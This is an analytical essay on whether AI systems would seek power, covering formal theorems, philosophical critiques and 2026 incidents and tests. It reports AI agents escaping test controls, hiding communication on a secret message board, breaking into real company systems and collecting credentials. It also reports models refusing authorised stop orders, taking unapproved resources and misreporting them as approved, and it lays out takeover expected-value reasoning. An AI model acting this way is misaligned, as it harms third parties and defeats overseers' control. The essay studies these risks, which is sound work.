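Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

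Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hallway with two rooms, A and B, and it can stay in either one forever. The robot cares about its average reward over the long run, so the junction and the hallway, which it passes through once, make no difference. Suppose the rewards for the three places where it can end up are 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them:

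| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Right |

Turning right is best in four of the six cases, because it keeps two options open and turning left keeps only one. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. They take any reward function, list every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, and say that "most" reward functions favour a move if at least as many reshufflings favour it as oppose it. Whatever the three rewards are, shutdown is never best in more of the reshufflings than turning right. With 99 rooms instead of two, and all the rewards different, shutdown would be best in only 1 percent of the reshufflings.

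They also define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't change. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. The hallway has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two.

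The theorem covers much larger environments with the right kind of symmetry. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies can reach only one final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

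An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and an AI that doesn't care what happens in one region will move resources out of it whenever they are more useful elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that a result like this depends on how an agent trades off the things it values. The model would be alarming if the AI didn't care about the region where people live, but that premise needs a separate argument.

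Turner and colleagues' theorem applies only to optimal policies, and they acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed this assumption and found that many decision-making procedures are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, redirects the behaviour towards different outcomes. The result covers more realistic systems, but it still describes behaviour across many possible settings and doesn't predict which of those settings training will produce.

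### Counting sheep

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the theorem but objects to what people infer from it. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try.

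He then suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. In the robot example, suppose turning left leads to ten places for counting sheep. The robot can now end up in twelve places, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten of every twelve reshufflings. The reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely now implies that most reward functions favour counting sheep forever.

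If this prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, because an intelligent agent would realise that ten places for counting sheep are no better than one, then the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour. The objection is strong because the prediction depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Thorstad also denies that reshuffling an agent's rewards shows what it could easily have wanted. If he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values only the first, most ways of reshuffling his values would make him a criminal. But it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Garfinkel made much the same point using aeroplane windows.

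Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some reshufflings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That reply may be right, but it assumes that alignment is hard, so the theorem then gives no independent support to Carlsmith's premise 3.

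However, Thorstad himself predicts that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is also a claim about what training produces, and his objections to the theorem do not support it.

### Random desires

Gallow grants the defenders a great deal. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, is perfectly rational and has randomly chosen desires. Before we learn her desires, we have no reason to expect her to like one outcome more than another, and learning how much she likes one outcome wouldn't help us predict how much she likes any other. He then asks which choices she would probably make.

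In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. She is as likely to prefer leaving a factory alone as taking it over, however useful it might be for many goals, because she may care about anything that differs between the two futures. When there are more than two options or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds some biases, but they are weaker than Bostrom's list suggests.

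One is a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results is usually a mixture of things Sia likes and dislikes, so its value tends to be middling. An option whose result is certain is more often the best or the worst available. If her liking for each outcome follows the same bell curve, the spread in an option's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for an even chance of two results, and 0.5 for four equally likely results. In one of Gallow's illustrations, this makes Sia 38 percent likely to choose one act, 33 percent another and 29 percent a third. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving her own mind would leave less to chance. If anything, she would find it harder to predict what she would do with a better mind.

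Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* if she keeps them, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. If she cares only about the prizes, she strictly prefers to keep her desires half the time and is indifferent the other half. If she breaks ties at random, she keeps them 75 percent of the time. But Gallow thinks a real agent might also care how it got the prize. There are then three outcomes: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time, which is a smaller bias.

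Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has the goal that would make dropping it a mistake. This seems more convincing for an agent that drops a goal on its own than for one deciding today whether to let somebody change its goals next week, since the second agent still has its old goal when it decides.

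The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take one of five prizes as they appear on successive days, there is one way to take the first and four ways to wait for another, so she has an 80 percent chance of waiting on the first day. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a desire to survive. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. With nine possible rounds, she has ten plans, and only one of them avoids the gun. If she is equally likely to choose each plan, she has a 90 percent chance of playing at least once.

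Gallow adds that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false but contains "some grains of truth". In his view, these give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

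Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results, like many of the arguments he criticises, assume random desires, though nobody plans to build an AI that way. Convergence could be much stronger than it is for Sia if training produces goals that need a lot of computing power or freedom from interference, and weaker if training produces modest goals. They advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have.

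Philosophers have questioned other parts of the thesis too. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, observes that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument.

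### Tarsney's defence

The most careful formal defence comes from Tarsney, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. In his view, Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to supply some of that support without assuming a particular kind of reward or environment.

Each way an agent could act from a given position leads to a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Tarsney counts a position as more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and he considers four meanings of "wider". He then asks which of two positions an agent with randomly chosen goals would choose.

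| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and something more | More likely than the other |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Almost certain |
| The same as the other after swapping some outcomes around, and something more | At least as likely as the other |
| The same after swapping outcomes, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than the other |

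Extra money roughly fits the second row if it raises the agent's chance of getting whatever it wants. Survival usually fits one of the first two rows, because a living agent can always do nothing, which Tarsney assumes would have about the same effect as being dead, and can also do many other things. Free information never makes a position worse, since the agent can ignore it. These results support three items on Bostrom's list, though Tarsney admits that they idealise real choices.

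Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care how she reaches them. Tarsney recognises that some agents might dislike seeking power in itself. Nobody could then be certain that an agent would choose the more powerful position, but he thinks it would probably still be the likelier choice, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect a dislike of power than a liking for it. Developers, however, know something about the systems they train, and they are trying to instil this dislike.

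Tarsney also limits his own defence by proving that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, and the other nine share the rest equally.

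An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with any other gets what it wants every time in the first position and about 92 percent of the time in the second. An agent that accepts only one outcome succeeds 11 percent of the time in the first position and 25 percent in the second. The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't predict which position an AI would choose without knowing something about its goals.

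This matters less if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict the behaviour of AI systems well if they have a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they are already very satisfied or stand to lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many powerful agents, like the present one, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems would do in such a world.

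One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that they would all agree to whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could have the power to decide only if the others lacked the power to object. He leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others, which is the most important question for Carlsmith's argument.

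### From random goals to trained ones

Defenders of the argument don't have to assume that goals are random. Carlsmith, Dung, and Ngo and Bales all argue that people will deploy misaligned systems and that these systems would seek dangerous amounts of power. Their reasons are the two obstacles Carlsmith described, flawed rewards and goals that don't carry over from training. Bales and colleagues illustrate the second with a system trained to collect virtual apples while monsters attacked it. The system learned to pick up shields and kept collecting them after the researchers removed the monsters.

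Bales and colleagues add routes to power that don't depend on a single highly capable system. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of moderately capable systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, for example by letting AI control military drones. Someone might even give an AI the goal of seeking power, in which case its power-seeking wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence.

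Some critics object that highly intelligent machines would reflect on their goals and reject terrible ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without rejecting their goals. People with general intelligence have often had dangerous goals, so critics need a reason to think that machines with general intelligence would not.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should fear it. The argument requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighs everything. He doesn't think examples from simple systems show misalignment on this scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that tries to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone on Earth tumours and using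 them as test subjects. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The model's answer is good evidence against the old story of a machine too literal to understand what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because an AI can understand morality without caring about it, and one that was hiding bad goals would give the same answer. Thorstad himself separated moral understanding from moral motivation in his 2024 paper. He wrote that defenders must show that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation. (Researchers have since tested how models behave when they have something to gain.)

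### Carlsmith's framework and his concession

Carlsmith had similarly argued that power can be useful to an AI without the AI seeking it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he lists what has to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to plan, act on its plans and stick to them, and the plans it considers must include ways of taking over. It must also care about some result in the world, over a period long enough for it to take power and then use it. For example, an AI that only cares about fetching coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a week.

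Even an AI that meets all these conditions may have better things to do. Carlsmith names five factors that affect its choice: how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much it would value the world after a successful one, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He describes the choice as roughly a comparison of expected values. One way to write it is that the AI tries to take over if

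*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *S* is the value it places on success after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps, *F* is the value of failure, and *B* is the value of its best peaceful option. The table shows how high *p* would have to be with some invented values.

| Best peaceful option | Successful takeover | Failed takeover | Chance of success needed |
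|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | Above 90% |
| 90 | 100 | −100 | Above 95% |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

In all four cases, power would be useful to the AI. Whether it tries to take power depends on the other factors in the table, which developers can influence. They can make cooperation more rewarding, train the AI to dislike lying and killing, or improve security so that an attempt would probably fail. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares this to how societies limit crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

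He argues that the classic argument avoids these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 100 percent, so it has little reason to fear failure. If it dislikes killing, it can probably take over without killing. An AI that values its best peaceful option at 90 would then attempt a takeover even if it valued the result at only 91. Bostrom's example of a machine that seizes the world's resources to keep checking its paperclip count makes sense only if the machine risks and gives up almost nothing by seizing them.

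Carlsmith finds weak points even with this assumption. An AI might want to rule a flourishing kingdom but not the radioactive ruins left by conquering it with nuclear weapons. It might also have other desires that matter more to it, like a person who wants to make one paperclip but would rather spend the week with their family than spend a month conquering the world. He also cites Garfinkel's objection about possible and likely designs, and he calls it an open empirical question whether developers can select strongly enough for safe motivations.

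In the comments on the framework, a reader complained that the 2021 report had ignored the costs and benefits an AI would weigh before a takeover, but withdrew the complaint after Carlsmith showed that the report did discuss them. Carlsmith still acknowledged that the report's discussion of instrumental convergence was "one of the weakest parts", partly because of the issue the reader had raised. The report had argued that a misaligned planner would seek power on some inputs. He wrote that showing it would do so on the inputs it actually receives requires assessing how well people can control its goals, abilities and circumstances together. He described his 2021 attempt at this as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument. In his view, there is no very clean argument about AI systems that couldn't take over easily, only a list of reasons for concern that grow stronger as takeover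 becomes easier.

### A narrower premise

The premise has survived, but in a narrower form. Tarsney repaired the usefulness claim by stating precise versions of it and proving them. The claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe now depends on what goals training gives them and how easily they could win. Nobody has refuted this claim under conditions that make it plausible, such as a badly misaligned system with an easy path to near-absolute power. It remains unproven that those conditions are likely by default, and the theorems about random goals can't prove it.

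The narrower premise also affects Carlsmith's arithmetic, because easy takeover makes an attempt both more likely and more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that misaligned systems could take over easily. If they could, they would try with a probability of 70 percent and succeed with a probability of 90 percent. Otherwise, they would try with a probability of 20 percent and succeed with a probability of 10 percent. The chance of a successful takeover is

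0.30 × 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.203, or about 20 percent.

In an invented example, the average chance of a takeover attempt is 35 percent and the average chance of success is 34 percent, so multiplying the averages would give a risk of only 12 percent. About 93 percent of the risk comes from worlds where takeover is easy. Preventing those worlds from arising would reduce the risk to 2 percent.

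Carlsmith's 2021 report avoided assuming a sudden takeoff or a single dominant system, yet the clearest case for expecting an AI to seize power now starts from something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. In the later essay, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if progress were very fast, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent this with the help of other AI systems. He is less hopeful about the danger from those other systems, which might join forces against people or separately stop taking instructions.

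## What evidence has shown about each premise, 2023 to 2026

When Carlsmith wrote his report, there was little evidence about how AI systems behave when power would be useful to them. Two years later, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) collected the evidence that had appeared and matched it to his premises. She reviewed the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. She acknowledged that she had interviewed no sceptics.

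Her review focuses on alignment difficulty (premise 3) and harmful power-seeking (premise 4). She splits premise 3 into the two obstacles Carlsmith had described, calling flawed rewards "specification gaming" and goals that don't carry over from training "goal misgeneralization".

| Claim | Evidence Hadshar found | Her assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Many examples, a few of them in systems already in use | Strong, but perhaps never extreme enough to be catastrophic |
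| Goal misgeneralization | A few demonstrations and no real-world harm | Speculative |
| Power-seeking | Formal proofs and simple simulations, but no convincing real case | Strong in theory, weak in practice |

One system already in use predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were no sicker. A skin cancer detector, by contrast, was useless on new patients because it had learned to treat a tumour photographed beside a ruler as malignant. A system that has learned the wrong goal will often be bad at its job too, and then nobody will want to deploy it.

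Hadshar concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive", and that it was hard to be extremely confident either way. She rated the theory of power-seeking highly, partly because of theorems that Thorstad later criticised. She suggested that real examples of power-seeking might be missing because the systems of 2023 weren't goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, examples should appear as agents get better at planning, and by 2026 it was possible to check whether they had.

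### Whether today's agents are APS systems

Premise 1 is that AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness will be possible and affordable to build by 2070. Some of the best evidence comes from an accident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

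Hacking is one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that brings real power. The agents found previously unknown flaws, combined them, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. This was clearly advanced work, though OpenAI did not compare the agents with the best human hackers, which is the standard in Carlsmith's definition.

The same incident is evidence of planning. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not yet operate alone for long. Five months later, OpenAI's agents pursued their aims for days, left notes for each other and divided up the work.

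Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness was whether a system could foresee the results of resisting shutdown and plan accordingly. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) ran a similar test. They gave models a series of jobs on a Linux computer and, in some runs, warned that a model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up its score after finishing a job. At 69 percent, it wrote that it would fix some earlier failures to get above 70, and went back to do so. The model used a prediction about its own shutdown to decide what to do, though noticing a threshold stated in the instructions is much easier than understanding how power works in the world.

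A strict reader could still object that no single system clearly has all three properties, but there are more than 40 years left to build one. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and that the length of the tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, around the end of 2030 they would manage tasks that take a month of full-time work. Bengio and colleagues thought progress might slow, continue or speed up before then, but even a long slowdown would leave decades to spare. The low probabilities that Wallace and Aschenbrenner gave premise 1 (10 and 25 percent) are now very hard to defend.

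Premise 2 concerns incentives to build and deploy APS systems. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 to 46 percent between December 2024 and mid-2025. These figures are limited evidence for the premise, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email isn't deploying an APS system. Stronger evidence is that developers have made planning agents a major focus and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents. Thorstad's estimate of 20 percent for this premise made sense if ordinary AI tools could do the valuable work without planning, but developers are investing heavily in the expectation that they can't.

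### Tests that gave models a chance to misbehave

Premises 3 and 4 are about what such systems do when power would help them. Laboratory experiments had already shown that a model told to reach a goal "at all costs" might disable a simulated monitoring system. Because of that instruction, the experiments showed what a model can do under pressure but gave little evidence of what it tends to do in ordinary work.

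Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to measure the tendency. They designed seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Ten models did every task in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

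The models took the shortcut in 86 cases, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to the rate, but when the official procedure could not succeed, the rate rose from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. When this happened in the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, whereas GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and said the finance department would sort it out later.

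The researchers also compared two versions that permitted the shortcut, and models used it 7.6 percentage points less often in the one where it didn't help with the task. This supports the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, that systems take such actions because they are useful. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, though some models misreported what they had done, for instance by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

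Azarm and colleagues found even less power-seeking. They tested seven models on 2,800 jobs, such as creating a user account with limited access, and looked for signs that the model had taken more control than it needed. An AI judge flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of those, or 1.4 percent of the total. The corrected rate for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started on later jobs before they were assigned, which the researchers attributed to confusion. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, they told a model to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them.

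The low overall rate excludes refusals to stop work, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately as resistance to changes in the model's goal. Partway through some runs, the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, ordering the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 percent. Opus wrote that an impostor must have stolen the code. Refusing such orders is useful in a system that strangers will try to trick, but it also means that the people in charge can't rely on the system to stop.

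Neither study shows that the best-behaved models are safe. A model that never misbehaves in 168 attempts could still misbehave almost 2 percent of the time, which would matter a great deal over millions of tasks. Both studies also used short tasks and examined power only as a means to an end. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether models value power for its own sake by asking how they would act in situations where they have no task to complete.

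### Break-ins during evaluations

The July break-in began as an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI had given its agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that required exploiting software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, set up a secret message board and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident. This fits the finding by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues that misbehaviour rises when honest work can't succeed.

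According to OpenAI, some agents then turned from their own tasks to collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. This is the kind of example Hadshar could not find in 2023, and it closely resembles Bostrom's prediction about resources. But the agents' goal was still very limited. Most already had the right answers and kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's account gives no sign that control over people was one of their goals.

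OpenAI's explanation involves both of the obstacles behind premise 3. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this specification gaming. The secret messages probably came from training agents to work in teams, a habit that OpenAI believes carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. This resembles goal misgeneralization, the obstacle for which Hadshar had found the weakest evidence, although the agents may have learned a habit rather than a goal.

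The incident only partly fits Carlsmith's argument. Premise 4 concerns deployed systems, but the main model was an internal research system that OpenAI never intended to release. Carlsmith had left laboratory escapes outside his premises and expected them to add little to the risk. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but with weaker safeguards than customers get.

Anthropic then audited its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so the search doesn't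 support a risk estimate of one in 120 million.

The models behaved differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued anyway. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had recognised that this was wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. A third model, used only for research, scanned about 9,000 real targets before stopping itself. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its practice target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*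 says the model tried eight times to end the task, found no way out and then attacked a real machine.

The models behaved badly partly because they mistook the real world for a test, whereas safety researchers often worry that a model will behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The mistaken setup explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

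Observers disagreed about what had failed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in his field would see Anthropic's mistake as sloppy (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thought the more important failure was that the models tried to hack targets they should have known were real. Carlsmith's idea of practical PS-alignment covers both complaints, since it depends on a system's objectives and on how well people control its circumstances. In these tests, people had unknowingly lost control of the circumstances, and the models' objectives were not good enough to make up for that.

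Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes for each new model, contain evidence for and against the premises. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned release to date, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A much more capable system can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, because it can do more harm when it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, rates that model slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly to serve a user's goals, and studies of its internal workings indicated that it knew it was breaking the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risks on its own initiative than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it more often said it might be in a test, which makes the good result harder to interpret.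 After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

This evidence supports part of premise 3, since training has produced useful systems that pursue their tasks in harmful ways. It doesn't establish that safe systems are much harder to build, because some models avoided misbehaving in nearly every test that gave them an incentive to, and developers are still learning how to train models. On premise 4, AI agents have sought power in ways nobody intended. The known damage is stolen credentials, limited private data and some compromised machines, which amounts to far less than a trillion dollars.

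### Warning shots and the response

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Carlsmith had expected several warning shots, and whether people learn from them affects how likely premise 5 (disempowerment) is.

People were slow to notice. The first entry on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI's security alert came 68 days later, on 19 July. An internal team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. They removed the exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the message board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. Anthropic didn't find its earliest case, from January, until August. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found these attacks "because they started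 looking for them".

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted quickly. It connected the suspicious activity to Hugging Face within a day and told the public the next day. It locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs, and promised stricter isolation and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate independently (OpenAI, 2026). Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found a warning shot of its own. But both companies kept developing more capable models, and OpenAI's August account mentions its next model.

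Governments had some rules and institutions in place before the summer. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such measures were voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models and published an account of its own incident. In the United States, the specialists who spoke to Gallagher and colleagues mostly discussed national security. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, wanted companies and the government to expand access to AI for cyber defence, because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack. Better defences would make a takeover harder, but expanding access also puts more powerful AI to use. According to thezvi, many people still thought the affair was a marketing stunt.

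Both sides of the earlier debate can find support here. Garfinkel expected that AI systems would fail visibly before they could do irreversible harm, and these systems did. The agents also got in each other's way, and people stopped them once they looked. Kokotajlo expected people to respond badly to warnings, and the first repair failed within days. Neither observation is much evidence for or against the 40 percent Carlsmith gave premise 5, which assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A company can turn off a research model far more easily than a government could remove misaligned systems that a whole economy depends on.

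### Why data cannot settle premise 6

Premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly empirical, and research on AI systems' goals could make a good or bad outcome look more likely. But two people could agree that AI rulers would keep everyone healthy, free to live as they liked and unable ever to regain control, and still disagree about whether humanity had lost its future or found good government. No further fact about the AI would settle that disagreement. The premise also can't be tested in advance, because people who gave up power permanently and regretted it would learn of their mistake too late to act on it.

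### The product with two premises settled

The evidence is strongest for premises 1 and 2. The simplest way to update the 2021 estimates is to set both to 100 percent and leave the other four alone. For Carlsmith, that gives

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10 percent.

The same change has very different effects on his reviewers.

| Person | Original product | With premises 1 and 2 certain | Increase |
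|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% | 1.4 times |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% | 1.9 times |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5 times |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% | 6.7 times |
| Wallace (no figure for premise 6) | 1.7% | 21% | 12.5 times |

People who had expected a long wait or weak incentives have to revise their estimates the most. Wallace's estimate goes from well below Carlsmith's to about twice as high. The gap between Carlsmith's and Garfinkel's estimates shrinks from a factor of 12.7 to 5.9. Thorstad's estimate stays near zero because of his figures for premises 3 and 5.

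These totals are only illustrative, and treating premise 2 as certain is a simplification. More importantly, the remaining credences should change too. Each was an average over all the ways the earlier premises might come true, including APS systems arriving in 2065 after decades of safety research. Carlsmith gave APS systems about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2070, so arrival by 2030 accounts for only about three tenths of the cases he was averaging over.

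Suppose he had thought that alignment would prove much harder in 54 percent of the early cases and 34 percent of the late ones. These average to his 40 percent. Learning that the systems have arrived early would then raise premise 3 to 54 percent and his total to about 13 percent. (The 54 and 34 are invented, since he gave no such breakdown.)

Wallace has an even stronger reason to reconsider, because his optimism about alignment relied on developers understanding their systems' goals. If today's agents qualify as APS systems, developers have built them without that understanding. Aschenbrenner had counted on people having years of experience with other powerful AI tools before the first APS system, but they have had less than he expected.

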